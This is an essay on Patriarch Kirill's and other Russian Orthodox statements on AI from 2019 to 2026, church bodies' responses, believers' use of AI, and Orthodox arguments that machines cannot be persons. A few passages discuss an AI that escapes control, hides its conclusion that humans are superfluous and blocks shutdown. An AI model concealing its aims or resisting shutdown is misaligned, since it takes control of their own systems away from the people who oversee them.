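# Russian Orthodox and Wider Eastern Orthodox Warnings about Artificial Intelligence

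## Patriarch Kirill's warnings from 2019 to 2026 and the beliefs behind them

Eastern Orthodoxy is a communion of about fifteen self-governing churches with more than 200 million members, most of them in Eastern Europe. The largest is the Russian Orthodox Church, or Moscow Patriarchate, which Patriarch Kirill has headed since 2009. Since 2019 Kirill has linked digital technology, and later artificial intelligence (AI), with the Antichrist and the prophecies of the Apocalypse. His most recent warning came on 26 November 2026. The church itself has no official position on AI. The Holy Synod, the small council of bishops that governs the church between larger councils, did not order one drafted until October 2026.

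### Who speaks for the Orthodox

A speech by Patriarch Kirill carries great weight with Russian clergy and believers, but it is not doctrine and has no authority outside his own church. Orthodoxy has no pope. The Ecumenical Patriarch of Constantinople ranks first in honour but cannot give orders to the other churches, and Moscow broke off communion with him in October 2018 in a dispute over Ukraine. Doctrine rests on decisions that councils of bishops make and the churches later accept. Within the Russian Church, the patriarch likewise presides, but the bishops adopt official teaching together, as they did in 2000 with a long document on church and society. News coverage often blurs the difference between Kirill's statements and church teaching. For example, the Russian state broadcaster RT gave one of his speeches on AI the headline *Russian Church warns of ‘Apocalypse’*, though the line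 beneath it names only Kirill.

Kirill, born Vladimir Gundyaev in Leningrad in 1946, ran the church's foreign relations for two decades before he became patriarch. He is close to the Russian state. In September 2022 he preached that a soldier who dies doing his duty in Ukraine washes away his sins. He speaks regularly in parliament, and in *Доклад Святейшего Патриарха Кирилла на XIII Рождественских Парламентских встречах* (Kirill, 2025) he thanked the State Duma, the lower house, for the chance to address it again.

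Kirill made his fullest statement on AI at the World Russian People's Council, a forum largely of his own creation that brings together clergy, officials and public figures. Despite its name, it is not a church council. Kirill proposed it in the early 1990s, when he was a metropolitan (a senior bishop), and in its first years everything depended on his personal organising. This account comes from an interview with Alexander Shchipkov, the Council's deputy head and a member of the Duma, which the Orthodox media group Radonezh reprinted as *Всемирный русский народный собор — детище Патриарха Кирилла* (2026).

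### The Antichrist, the katechon and the image of God

The word "Antichrist" comes from the New Testament letters of John, and later Christian teaching linked it to two other passages. In 2 Thessalonians 2, Paul describes a "man of lawlessness" who will sit in God's temple and proclaim himself God, until Christ returns and destroys him. Revelation 13 describes a beast with authority over every people and nation. A second beast makes the world worship the first, gives breath to an image of it so that the image speaks, and forces everyone to take a mark on the right hand or forehead, without which nobody can buy or sell. Christians drew from these texts the figure of a final deceiver who rules the whole world, partly by controlling everyday life.

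Paul adds that something is holding the man of lawlessness back. The Greek word is *katechon*, "the one who restrains", and Paul does not say who or what it is. John Chrysostom, a preacher of the late fourth century whom the Orthodox revere, took it to be the Roman Empire, because no rival could make himself ruler of the world as long as people feared the empire. This reading gave a state a role in the history of salvation, and Christians continued to use it after Rome fell. In the early sixteenth century Philotheus, a monk of Pskov, wrote that two Romes had fallen and that Moscow was the third. Many Russian writers since then have described Russia as the restraining power.

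The word "apocalypse" can mislead English readers. It is Greek for "unveiling", and in Russian it is an ordinary name for the Book of Revelation, which ends with Christ's victory and a new creation. A preacher who says the book's prophecies are close is therefore predicting more than disaster. In November 2024, Kirill told the World Russian People's Council that Christians "are not afraid of the so-called end of the world" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Patriarch Kirill dismisses nuclear fears*, 2024) and that they await Christ. He added that this hope gave them no excuse to "sit idly by" while evil triumphed. According to *Patriarch Kirill*, from the Orthodox news site SPZh, he also said that Russians were called to be "warriors of the Lord".

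In Genesis 1, God makes human beings in his image and likeness, and Orthodox writers often give the two words different meanings. John of Damascus, whose eighth-century summary of doctrine is still a standard work, took the image to mean intellect and free will, which everybody has, and the likeness to mean growth in virtue, which a person can achieve or neglect.

### The television interview of January 2019

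Kirill made his argument about gadgets on 7 January 2019, Orthodox Christmas Day, in an interview with the state channel Rossiya-1. The Moscow Times' *Russian Patriarch Warns ‘Antichrist’ Will Control Humans Through Gadgets* reports the main steps. Devices collect data about their users, including their "location, interests and fears", and outsiders who hold this data can use it to control them. If the data and the means of access are all held in one place, whoever runs it controls everyone. The Antichrist, Kirill said, is just such a person, at the head of the worldwide web and "controlling the entire human race". He therefore saw control from a single point as a harbinger of the Antichrist's coming, dangerous in itself whoever builds it, and concluded that no single centre of control and access should exist.

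Kirill told an interviewer that he did not entirely oppose gadgets, but he warned against "falling into slavery" to smartphones.

A secular critic of surveillance could make every step of this argument except the last, where theology supplies a final user for the system and turns a question about privacy into one about salvation. The weak point comes earlier, in the move from knowledge to control. Knowing what people fear helps an advertiser or a police force to influence them, but influencing many people some of the time falls well short of controlling each of them. There was also no single centre in 2019, when competing companies and rival governments held the data. Kirill's wording allows for this, since he said there should be no such centre "if we don't want to bring the apocalypse closer". He thereby assumes that people can hasten or delay the end, and the idea of the katechon rests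 on the same assumption.

### St Petersburg, the Supreme Church Council and the Kremlin

At the St Petersburg International Cultural Forum in September 2024, Kirill turned to AI. He granted that it has great computing power and could bring significant technical advances, and he called such progress a possible blessing as well as a threat. He then warned of an apocalyptic future for humanity if it lost its religious and moral values, as www1.ru's *Патриарх Кирилл предрек апокалипсис* (2024) reports. His 2019 warning was also conditional, but then people could avoid bringing the Apocalypse closer by keeping control dispersed. Now they had to keep their faith, which AI made more dangerous to lose.

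The next two statements were more modest. On 25 June 2025 Kirill chaired the Supreme Church Council, which is made up mainly of the heads of the church's departments. The agenda, given in Orthodoxia News Agency's *Святейший Патриарх Кирилл возглавил очередное заседание Высшего Церковного Совета* (2025), included a report on the challenges of AI by Bishop Siluan of Peterhof, chairman of the Synod's commission on bioethics. Kirill told the meeting that the changes AI brings "must not undermine the fundamental values of human existence". This quotation is translated from the Greek of Orthodoxia News Agency's *Ο Πατριάρχης Μόσχας για τις επιπτώσεις της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στην πνευματική ζωή* (2025).

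On 27 January 2026, Kirill spoke at the Kremlin to the International Christmas Educational Readings, the church's yearly congress on education. Orthodoxia News Agency's *Μόσχας Κύριλλος* (2026) reports his warning that the uncontrolled spread of AI in schools could weaken pupils' natural intelligence. This is the easiest of his claims about AI to test, since researchers can compare pupils who rely on such tools with pupils who do not. The word "uncontrolled" also leaves room for supervised use. The warning is relevant to what he said ten months later, because people who have stopped exercising their own judgement are badly placed to supervise a machine.

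### The World Russian People's Council, 26 November 2026

Kirill gave his fullest statement as the main speaker at the 28th World Russian People's Council, in the Cathedral of Christ the Saviour in Moscow. Its theme was "Unity of the people and spiritual sovereignty as the foundation of Russia's development". Officials read out greetings from President Vladimir Putin, the prime minister and the heads of both houses of parliament, and two television channels carried the session live, according to Radonezh's *Святейший Патриарх Кирилл возглавил пленарное заседание XXVIII Всемирного русского народного собора* (2026).

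The speech opened with sanctions and foreign enemies rather than AI, according to the text Ivanov (2026) printed for the newspaper Zavtra in *Религиозное мировоззрение — это гарантия суверенитета всего человечества*. Kirill said that Russia was again a stumbling block for forces that seek to dominate the world, as it had been in 1812 and 1941. He said that earlier enslavers had relied almost entirely on weapons, while their successors had finance, information and a growing range of ways to influence people's minds and feelings, which they used to try to make humanity "an obedient mass in the hands of the chosen". He then asked whether losing independence had ever led to progress, and defined development as realizing one's own inner potential rather than copying others.

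Meduza's *Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill says God will task Christians with taming AI* (2026), a condensed paraphrase, reports Kirill's view that AI can do both good and harm. He argued that AI claims the right to decide for people, which relieves them of the need to think and take responsibility, and that some people already treat its advice as objective truth. NEWSru.co.il's *Патриарх Кирилл* (2026), which drew on the state news agency TASS, reports that he doubted development could benefit humanity if people lost the ability to make their own decisions.

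Kirill considered AI a greater force than nuclear energy, as Kommersant's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ* (2026) reports. Infox.ru's *Христиане должны укротить ИИ, иначе будет апокалипсис* (2026) reports a stronger comparison, that AI is "possibly" more powerful and dangerous than nuclear weapons. Kirill also cited scientists working on neural networks, the technology behind current AI, who were "sounding the alarm" that it might escape control. He thought this fear had serious grounds, as Ananyeva (2026) reported in *Патриарх Кирилл* for the state news site Vesti.

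In the passage that made the headlines, Kirill then said others fear that an AI in charge of all life-support processes through an army of robots may decide that people are "a superfluous link in this production chain". He asked what fate would then await humanity, and said, "As never before, the fulfilment of the prophecies of the Apocalypse seems close." He attributed the robot scenario to other people's fears, and in his own voice said only that fulfilment "seems" close. The NEWSru.co.il headline, however, drops "seems" and names AI as the cause, as though he had said so. None of the quotations that NEWSru, Kommersant and Infox printed gives a date or mentions the Antichrist.

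Kirill said that AI already surpasses human beings in many respects, but that people keep two advantages, will and morality. "Only on this field of will and morality can man prove stronger" and keep the power of AI under his own direction. Kirill argued that a world of unrestrained consumption and pleasure destroys both qualities, and that only faith in God gives a chance of preserving them. In his view, strengthening a religious worldview therefore guarantees the sovereignty of all humanity. His pairing of will and morality resembles John of Damascus's account of the human being, in which free will is the image of God that people are given and virtue is the likeness they have to work for.

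Kirill uses "will" to mean self-mastery, the ability to refuse what one wants, rather than freedom of choice. Elsewhere in the speech he attacked those who tell the young to "become free", saying they mean free of duties to society, ancestors, faith and country. Radonezh's *Святейший Патриарх Кирилл рассказал, какую свободу предлагают России ее недруги* (2026) reports him as saying that Christian freedom is freedom from sin, and that freedom without moral foundations is slavery. A person who lacks self-mastery will also find it hard to refuse a machine that can make decisions for them.

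Kirill said Orthodox Christians should not despair, because God will give Christians the mission of taming the new force. He said Russia has a special part in this because its people combine the highest scientific and technical knowledge with deep faith and offer an alternative to the civilisation of consumption. Kommersant also reports his view that the "religious outlook" on world affairs that survives in Russia will keep neural networks from prevailing over human reason, and that Russia and its people are responsible for this before the whole world.

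### Could will and morality keep control?

Between the 2019 interview and the 2026 speech, Kirill's fear shifted from a person who would use machines to rule people to a machine that might do without people altogether. Scripture fits the earlier fear much better. The beast of Revelation 13 wants worshippers, and the mark ties them into an economy he controls, so an emptied world would be of no use to him. The speaking image, the nearest thing in the text to an AI, serves the beast. The earlier fear still appears in the opening of the 2026 speech, where the "chosen" work on the minds of an obedient mass.

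The remedy also changed, from a rule about how to build networks to a demand on people's character. Whether it would work depends on when people apply it. Many people have to agree before a society lets AI run its power grid, food supply and courts, and they usually do so gradually, for convenience. Will and morality matter a great deal at that stage. A judge who insists on reading the file, or a ministry that keeps a human being answerable for deaths in its hospitals, retains power that others would give away. Kirill's complaint about people who take AI's advice as truth and his warning about schools both concern this stage.

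The argument is much weaker once the handover is complete. In the case Kirill described, a system already runs life support through robots and has concluded that people serve no purpose. To regain control, people would have to notice that conclusion, which a capable system might hide, and they would need a way to stop the system that it could not block. A strong will gives them a reason to shut it down but not the means. Kirill grants that AI is already stronger than people in many respects, and the reported speech does not explain how character would make up for inferior speed or planning. A believer may answer that God does not abandon those to whom he gives a task. That is a serious answer for someone who trusts in providence, but an engineer could not test it.

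His description of the danger also sits awkwardly with his description of the human advantage. If will is what people have and AI lacks, it is odd to fear that AI may "decide" that people are superfluous. The two statements are compatible, since a chess program pursues victory without wanting anything in the human sense. But then the lack of a will does not handicap the machine, and Kirill would have to say why possessing one helps its opponent. (Whether a machine could ever be the kind of being that has a will is a question that Orthodox theologians have taken up separately.)

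The least supported part of Kirill's argument is his claim that only faith will suffice. He reasons that unlimited consumption destroys self-command and that religion makes high moral demands. This shows that people need some discipline, but not that only believers can have it, and the ancient Stoics and many modern atheists are evidence to the contrary. Orthodox teaching holds that human effort without God's grace fails in the end, which would supply the missing step for those who already accept it. The claim also narrows during the speech, from faith in God to a mission for Christians and then to a special role for Russia. Jews and Muslims share the faith in God with which he begins, and senior clergy of Russia's other traditional religions were in the hall.

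Good character in most people would not restrain the few who build the most powerful systems. Kirill has a more ordinary proposal for that problem. According to Kommersant, he had earlier called on the state to keep strict control over the development of neural networks. This is hard to reconcile with his 2019 interview, because a state that supervises all the AI within its borders gathers much of the data and access that he did not want in one place. He could reply that he feared a centre for the whole world, and that a national government is one power among many, but he does not draw that distinction in the reports.

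### The political reading

Many observers see Kirill's warnings as political. Sizov (2026) writes in *Патріарх РПЦ Кирило закликає росіян приборкати штучний інтелект і попереджає про «Апокаліпсис»*, an article for a Ukrainian technology site, that Kirill's picture of Russia as a religious alternative to the civilisation of consumption repeats Putin's rhetoric. The setting and the references to 1812 and 1941 support this reading. Putin has warned that AI models trained on foreign values could pass those values on to Russians unnoticed. The Council's closing statement uses the language of the katechon, assigning Russia the mission of a "restraining force" (Radonezh, *Соборное слово XXVIII Всемирного русского народного собора*, 2026). In March 2024 the same forum used that language about the invasion of Ukraine, calling it a holy war in which Russia, as the one who restrains, protects the world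 from globalism and from a West that has fallen into Satanism.

Kirill's treatment of nuclear weapons is perhaps better evidence than the vocabulary. In November 2024, when Western governments were worried about Russian nuclear threats, he dismissed "alarmism and speculation on the nuclear topic" as a scare tactic of Russia's enemies, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. Two years later he ranked AI above nuclear energy and considered the alarm about AI well grounded. The speeches fit both a political and a religious explanation of this difference. The political one is that the nuclear arsenal is Russia's own and fear of it might weaken support for the war, whereas fear of AI can be directed at foreigners. The religious one is that a system that makes people's decisions for them wears away free will, in which John of Damascus saw the image of God. A bishop could well consider that harm worse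 than the death of the body from a bomb.

Some of what Kirill said, though, is hard to explain by politics alone. His 2019 argument applies to any single centre of control, including a Russian one. His warning about schools concerned children's minds and would make sense in any country. His insistence on moral foundations is also older than his interest in AI. Składanowski (2018), in *The Morality of Public Life as a Condition of Justice and Peace*, analysed an address in which Kirill told an international assembly of parliamentarians that moral consensus was the condition of just laws and true peace. However, Składanowski too placed that address in the context of the church's political engagement.

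The argument about AI in the 2026 speech would still run from the danger, through will and morality, to faith if the claim about Russia's special mission were removed. It would fail without faith, because nothing would be left to preserve the two human advantages. The national claim is therefore an addition to a religious argument, and the reported speech supports it with little more than the assertion that Russians are both learned and devout. Kirill himself might not accept this separation. Someone who believes that Russia is the katechon sees defending the Russian state and delaying the Antichrist as one task, and has no need to use either as a pretext for the other.

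## What Russian Church bodies have decided and what believers do

About twenty years before Kirill warned of a single centre of control, many members of his church had concluded that a government database was preparing the way for the Antichrist. The bishops took more than a decade to answer them in full. They have barely begun their work on AI, so the older dispute is the best guide to how that work may develop.

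### Barcodes and taxpayer numbers

Around 1999 the Russian government began giving residents a taxpayer number, known by its Russian initials INN. The application form carried a barcode. Barcodes of this type contain three pairs of thin separator lines that resemble the lines for a six, so opponents read them as 666, the number of the beast in Revelation 13. Some parishes refused to buy communion wine in bottles with a barcode, according to Christianity Today's *Russian Church Reassures Members Who Fear Codes Signify ‘The Beast’* (2001). A tax official estimated that about 1% of Russians had refused the number. Only 2 to 4% of the population went to church regularly, so if nearly all the refusers were churchgoers, at least a quarter of regular churchgoers had refused.

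According to *Radical Orthodox Anti-Globalism in 1999-2002* (Verkhovsky, 2003), the idea came from Greece, and its main early promoter in Russia was Tikhon Shevkunov, the head of a Moscow monastery with a large publishing house, who in 1998 treated the barcode as the advance of the Antichrist. Verkhovsky also lists the arguments campaigners used once the protest spread. Some said that 666 was hidden in the code, others that a lifelong number would displace a person's Christian name. They also feared that uniform computer records would lead to total control, and that the West, "world Jewry" or the Antichrist himself would absorb the Russian register into a worldwide system. The fear of total control does not depend on a hidden 666, and Kirill's 2019 argument is close to it.

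The objection about names has a basis in Orthodox practice. A baptismal name ties a believer to a patron saint, and priests and relatives use it when they pray for that person. Knorre and Murashova (2021), in *In the Beginning Was the Word… and in the End the Number?*, add that activists cited 1 Chronicles 21, in which God punishes King David's people after he takes a census. The activists also held that exhaustive knowledge of a human being belongs to God alone.

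The church's first response, on 7 March 2000, was half-hearted. The Holy Synod ruled that the taxpayer number was not the seal of the Antichrist, but it repeated the claim that barcodes contained 666 and asked the government to introduce a different system of codes for Russia. The campaign paused for some months, then returned on a much larger scale. Some priests denied communion to parishioners who had accepted a number.

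The Synod's Theological Commission, a panel of bishops and theologians, gave a clearer answer when it met on 19 and 20 February 2001. Its final document denied that barcodes or taxpayer numbers had any apocalyptic meaning, and condemned the campaigners for dividing the church. It conceded only that a "malicious will" might use globalisation to enslave people. Patriarch Alexei II, Kirill's predecessor, then wrote a letter for priests to read out in church. Christianity Today quotes him telling believers that they had "nothing to fear" and that accepting the number was a citizen's free choice, not a matter of doctrine. He reasoned that neither salvation nor spiritual death can come from an outside cause "without our personal participation".

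That principle settles the worry about the barcode, because a number on a form doesn't affect a person's will. It is less reassuring about AI as Kirill describes it, because if people stop making their own decisions, the technology has affected the participation that Alexei relied on.

The hierarchy also negotiated with the state for the people whose theology it had rejected. In September 2001 the tax ministry and the state savings bank ordered citizens to give their number whenever they paid taxes or fines. Verkhovsky records that they withdrew the order in December after talks with the Patriarchate. By then Tikhon had turned against the protest he had helped to start. He and other conservatives still opposed globalisation, but they argued that disobeying Putin's government was unpatriotic.

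### The Bishops' Council of 2013

In February 2013 the Russian Orthodox Church's Bishops' Council adopted a document on technologies for recording and processing personal data. Its main concern had shifted from prophecy to civil rights. The bishops told the authorities that many believers had reasons to prefer traditional forms of registration, and that forcing electronic ones on them was discriminatory and violated their constitutional rights. In a passage that Knorre and Murashova quote, the bishops warned that compulsory systems were creating "a stratum of people debarred from all the spheres of social and state life".

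The bishops could therefore reject the claim about the mark of the beast and still defend those who believed it. They asked the state to seek people's consent and offer a usable alternative, as a secular privacy campaigner might. But the phrase about people "debarred" from society recalls Revelation 13.

Later statements built on this document. On 30 January 2019, three weeks after his television interview, Kirill told a meeting in the State Duma that the Patriarchate was constantly receiving letters from people worried about electronic documents replacing paper ones. He referred his listeners to the 2013 text, Orthodoxia News Agency reports. Believers were therefore pressing him on the subject around the time he gave his warning about the Antichrist and gadgets. In August 2020, after months of pandemic restrictions, the Synod called many Christians' fears about digital control largely justified.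 It wanted society, including the church, to oversee digital identifiers, mass data collection and "automated decision-making that may infringe upon the rights of individuals", a phrase that covers many uses of AI.

### From Siluan's report to the Synod's decision

Bishop Siluan's report of 25 June 2025 brought the challenges of AI before the Supreme Church Council. Much of Kirill's opening speech at that meeting was calmer than most of his public statements. He said that irrational fear of the future was foreign to church tradition, and he called for the church to develop its own theological research. His main worry was that people would come to prefer talking to machines, which can be quicker and sometimes more rewarding than talking to each other. He argued that people who no longer communicate lose the capacity to love and forgive, and eventually cannot tell good from evil. Only then,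 he said, could they accept the Antichrist as a great leader. The danger he described was moral blindness, whereas in the 2019 interview it was surveillance. The full text is on Orthodoxia News Agency's site.

On 12 March 2026 the Synod considered the final document of January's Christmas Educational Readings, the congress where Kirill had warned about AI in schools. In the text published by Orthodoxia News Agency, *Итоговый документ XXХIV Международных Рождественских чтений «Просвещение и нравственность»* (2026), participants endorsed his warning but accepted that digital exercises help pupils. In a section on church, state and media, they wrote that AI must remain a tool for technical tasks "without access to decisions about the fate of the individual", and that society must strictly control its development. This rule would bar AI from deciding a prison sentence or a child's removal from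 a family. The rule remains a congress's conclusion, since the Synod considered the document, which is weaker than adopting it as church teaching.

Meanwhile a working group was preparing a fuller text within the Inter-Council Presence, the advisory body whose commissions draft documents for church councils. The 2013 document was also drafted there. Metropolitan Juvenaly, who chaired one of the commissions, presented that draft to the bishops, according to *Bishops’ Council of Russian Orthodox Church continues its work*, from the Moscow Patriarchate's Department for External Church Relations. Bishop Feoktist of Pereslavl leads the AI group, which covers AI "and other challenges" that technical progress poses to the Christian worldview. On 24 June 2026 he and the group's secretary, the priest Alexander Volkov, told their parent commission that they had brought in specialists from church and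 secular universities. The commission decided that work on the document should continue, Radonezh reports.

On 22 October 2026 the Synod gave the main responsibility for working out a church position on AI and other high technologies to another body, its bioethics commission, which it renamed the Commission on Bioethics and High Technologies. Siluan chaired the commission when he gave his 2025 report. The commission is to consult government agencies, scientists, businesses and civic organisations, involve other church departments, and submit its results to the church's leadership. The passages of the decision quoted by the state news agency RIA Novosti set no deadline.

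The church still has not adopted a position on AI. Feoktist's group can contribute under the October decision, but a specialist commission is now responsible. The Synod could issue the eventual text quickly, but approval by a Bishops' Council would give it the same standing as the 2013 document.

### The closing statement of November 2026

Five weeks later the World Russian People's Council unanimously approved a closing statement with a paragraph on AI. Radonezh printed the text, which describes the evolution of AI as "getting out of control" and as a challenge for all humanity. The participants wrote that people are losing control of technology they have handed over to AI. They thought it more serious that people risk losing themselves and their freedom by trusting machines with decisions and personal choices.

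The participants called for a system of international measures to reduce the risks but did not propose a treaty or an institution. They considered the decisive step to be each person's refusal to give up will and morality. Their paragraph follows Kirill's speech closely but leaves out his mentions of a robot army and the prophecies of the Apocalypse.

The call for international measures fits poorly with the statement's description of Russia as a restraining force and its complaint that the West has abandoned Christian values. An effective agreement on AI would have to include the United States, where many leading developers work, and Russia would have to accept some outside checks on its own systems. Hostile states agreed to such checks during the Cold War, but the participants did not explain how they would reconcile them with the sovereignty they were defending.

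### What church officials want

Officials who have spoken publicly about AI differ on where the danger lies. Evgenia Zhukovskaya, a member of the bioethics commission, told Vesti on 11 October 2026 that the church should learn to use AI as an auxiliary tool. She objected to making it a teacher and mentor or letting it replace the reason that God gave people. Her commission now has to draft the church's position, so her view may be a better guide to that position than the Patriarch's most dramatic lines.

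In an interview with Vesti on 18 October, Feoktist called for the state, and the state and church together, to regulate both AI and what it produces. His model was the church's Publishing Council, which reviews books and marks those that church shops may sell. He expected the church to find some similar way to judge whether AI content is "useful for the soul".

The comparison fails because a reviewer can read a finished book once for all its buyers, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. No council could read those answers before release. Reviewers could test a sample of answers or approve particular applications, but they would then be expressing confidence in a system's usual behaviour, not in each text. The proposal is more workable for prayer books, icons and teaching materials that church institutions themselves distribute.

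Tikhon Shevkunov, who once campaigned against barcodes, is now Metropolitan of Simferopol and Crimea. On 24 October RT reported his warning that AI carries serious risks if people with selfish aims gain control of it. The mention of selfish aims is RT's paraphrase. In the words RT quotes, Tikhon says that some of AI's creators use it properly and that the great danger lies with those who do not know "hygiene of thought". In 1998 he found evil in the code itself, but he now finds it in the people who use the technology, which is closer to what the Theological Commission taught in 2001.

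### A Russian AI with approved values

Some Orthodox nationalists want to go beyond checking what existing systems produce and create a Russian AI trained on approved texts. They include Konstantin Malofeev, founder of the television channel Tsargrad. Such an AI would address a worry that Putin has voiced for years. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he said that Western search engines and generative models were often selective and biased and sometimes ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture. He called a foreign monopoly on such systems in Russia unacceptable.

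The worry has a technical basis. A language model learns to predict text, and it picks up assumptions and tastes from its training material along with facts. Its developers then adjust its behaviour by rewarding some answers over others. A capable model needs trillions of words, far more than any collection of approved literature could supply, so builders of an approved AI would probably start with a general model and either retrain it on chosen texts or make it consult them before it answers. Either way, much of what the model had learned would still come from unapproved sources.

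Kirill's 2019 warning does not rule out such a system. A Russian model would compete with the American and Chinese ones, making control less concentrated worldwide. Kirill was already worried about foreign control in July 2019, when he told nuclear scientists that Russians might find themselves "slaves of this technological civilization controlling our sovereign country from outside" (quoted in Knorre and Murashova).

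Inside Russia the effect could be the reverse, because if officials approved one model and excluded the rest, a small group would decide what answers the whole country received. The model's operator could also record what people asked, including questions they would not ask a priest or a doctor. Kirill had warned against this concentration of data in his television interview.

In the 2013 document, the bishops insisted on consent and an alternative, which suggests a standard for judging later plans. A church-approved chatbot would meet it if believers were free to ignore the chatbot, just as the Publishing Council's stamp leaves readers free to shop elsewhere. A compulsory national model for schools or public services would not meet the standard, whatever texts it was trained on.

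### How believers use AI

The main evidence for believers' own behaviour is a study of social media. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Russian Orthodox Communities*, Dushakova and Dushakova (2024) looked at posts from 2023, the year when Russian text generators appeared alongside foreign ones such as ChatGPT. They searched Medialogia, a database that monitors about 250,000 platforms, for posts in which a term for AI appeared within 25 words of a term for a religious group, and found 3,043 messages. They concentrated on members of the Russian Orthodox Church and on Old Believers, whose forebears broke with the Church over seventeenth-century reforms to worship.

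Most of the discussion concerned dangers and the limits of acceptable use, and the researchers found no public debate about new opportunities or savings from automation. Few people objected to everyday use of AI as a tool, and many of the priests quoted in the posts considered it permissible and even convenient. People objected when AI seemed to intrude on the divine or replace a human being. One commenter mentioned an Orthodox blogger who asked a neural network to draw Christ, and thought it dangerous "to go that far". Volkov, later the secretary of Feoktist's group, said in November 2023 that a sermon had to be a pastor's personal word, but that clergy could use neural networks to find and analyse information. Headlines and readers focused mostly on the restriction on sermons.

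In another case, Russian media presented one priest's opinion as church policy. In April 2023 they reported that the church wanted to ban robots with human faces and voices, though it had issued no such demand. The source was a talk at a university round table by Fyodor Lukyanov, a priest who heads the Patriarch's commission on the family. He had proposed a ban on giving programs human characteristics and a legal duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI.

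The most common use of AI was making or editing images. Valaam Monastery, on an island in Lake Ladoga, posted nine pictures of itself made with the image generator Midjourney, and they drew a large response. In the diocese of Vyborg, the makers of a comic-style app about church life tried to generate its characters with AI. They were not satisfied with the results, so they hired artists to imitate the AI style, which they hoped would appeal to young people.

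Dushakova and Dushakova do not report the Antichrist or the mark of the beast as a theme in these posts. This is modest evidence against the idea that ordinary believers reacted to generative AI with the panic of 2000. The search would have missed a post that called ChatGPT the mark of the beast without naming Orthodoxy or another listed group nearby. The researchers often could not establish the religious affiliation of a profile's owner, and they give no figures for how many believers held each view. Their data end in December 2023, before Kirill's speeches on AI and the Synod's decision.

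In conversations and interviews, Old Believers told the researchers that they regularly used ChatGPT as an assistant but usually preferred not to write about it online. Some regarded the Moscow Patriarchate as too open to innovation and explained their refusal to use AI in some religious settings by saying "we're not the Russian Orthodox Church".

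## Why Orthodox theologians deny that a machine can be a person

Any document the Russian Church adopts on AI will need to explain what a human being is. On 10 June 2026 about fifty people, including theologians, philosophers and specialists in the digital humanities, met at the church's postgraduate school in Moscow to discuss Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. According to Radonezh, they found the encyclical ambiguous about the limits of human nature and wanted their own church's document to draw on Orthodox anthropology, the theology of the human being. Orthodox theologians who write about AI usually hold that a machine cannot be a person. They give several arguments, some much stronger than others.

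### A person is not a set of abilities

The Greek word *hypostasis* acquired its theological meaning in the fourth century, when Basil of Caesarea and his allies were trying to explain how God could be both one and three. They used "essence" for what Father, Son and Holy Spirit have in common, and "hypostasis" for each of the three. As Vougiouklakis (2024) explains, their hypostatic attributes distinguish them: the Father is unbegotten, the Son is begotten and the Spirit proceeds. Their abilities do not distinguish them, because all three have the same power and knowledge.

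Vladimir Lossky, a Russian émigré theologian who died in Paris in 1958, extended this reasoning to human beings in his essay *The Theological Notion of the Human Person*. He argued that "person" means that a human being cannot be reduced to his nature. For Lossky, the person is the one who has the nature, not an extra component such as a soul or an intellect, because any component would be part of that nature.

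Applied to AI, this argument implies that engineers do not bring a machine any closer to being a person by adding abilities to it, because a list of abilities only describes what something is like and cannot make it a someone. In *Personhood and artificial intelligence*, Doxastakis, a deacon of the Ecumenical Patriarch, goes further, writing that AI's operations lack hypostatic being and that "there is no 'who' behind its actions".

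Lossky's reasoning does not fully support that last step. If abilities do not make a person, then a brilliant machine may not be a person, but it does not follow that it is not one. Theologians recognise a newborn child as a person because the child is human, not because of anything the child can do. They have no such reason to recognise a machine as a person, so the claim that it is one is unsupported rather than refuted.

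The older vocabulary causes a further problem. John of Damascus used "hypostasis" for any particular thing that exists in its own right, and his examples are Peter, Paul and a certain horse. In this sense, Peter differs from the horse because his nature is rational. That makes nature decisive again, and someone could then ask whether a machine might come to have a rational nature. Lossky knew he was building on the Fathers, the revered teachers of the early church, rather than repeating them. He admitted that he had not found in their writings a developed doctrine of the human person to match their precise teaching on the persons of God.

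### Could a relationship make a machine a person?

John Zizioulas, a metropolitan of the Ecumenical Patriarchate who died in 2023, gave modern Orthodoxy its best-known theory of the person. In *Being as Communion* (1985) he argued that communion makes someone a person, so nobody exists first and enters into relationships afterwards. In his account, birth gives a human being a biological existence that is subject to necessity and ends in death, while baptism gives a new existence founded on a relationship with God that death cannot break. The Greek Herald's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Orthodox vision of the human person* applies Zizioulas's theory to AI, arguing that AI may simulate human interaction ever better without becoming a person.

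Zizioulas holds that relationships make persons, but his theory does not imply that chatbots become persons when people form close relationships with them. Communion, in his account, requires freedom on both sides, and the relationship that finally makes someone a person is with God. Some secular philosophers come near the view that human relationships could make a machine a person. Doxastakis cites Mark Coeckelbergh, for whom our ethical relation to robots depends less on their intrinsic properties than on the social settings in which we meet them. Doxastakis objects that this describes how humans relate to machines and leaves open what the machines are, though Zizioulas's conditions for communion and personhood provide a stronger objection.

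If the reply makes personhood depend on an ability to take part in relationships, though, it risks excluding people with profound cognitive disabilities, some of whom cannot do so in any way that others recognise. Ladas, who teaches at the University of Athens, writes in *Orthodox Christian Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that relationships are one of the main ways in which human dignity shows itself, "but not a condition for possessing that dignity". This is a better position than that of Doxastakis, who defines the human person by the "capacity for communion", because it protects every human being by resting dignity on God's act of creation. It also means that no observer could tell whether a machine, or anyone else, has this dignity by watching how it behaves.

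Historians have also questioned whether Zizioulas's theory is as old as he thought. In a 2002 article in *Modern Theology*, Lucian Turcescu argued that Zizioulas had read a modern contrast between "person" and "individual" into the fourth-century Fathers. According to Turcescu, Gregory of Nyssa described a person as a unique collection of properties, which is close to what Zizioulas dismissed as a mere individual. Aristotle Papanikolaou replied two years later that Zizioulas had started from the Orthodox belief in communion with God rather than from existentialist philosophy. Papanikolaou explained Zizioulas's motive better than he answered the point about Gregory's text. The dispute matters for AI because the Fathers carry great authority in Orthodox argument, and a machine could easily have a unique collection of properties.

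### Freedom, the body and theosis

Gregory of Nyssa, Basil's younger brother, wrote *On the Making of Man* around 379. He found the image of God above all in freedom. He held that the soul has no master and governs itself by its will, and that virtue must be voluntary. Gregory also thought that the body suited a reasoning creature. Because people have hands to gather and prepare food, their mouths did not have to be shaped for tearing grass or flesh and could be used for speech. He compared the mind to a musician who needs an undamaged instrument, and argued that damage to the body can silence the mind without destroying it.

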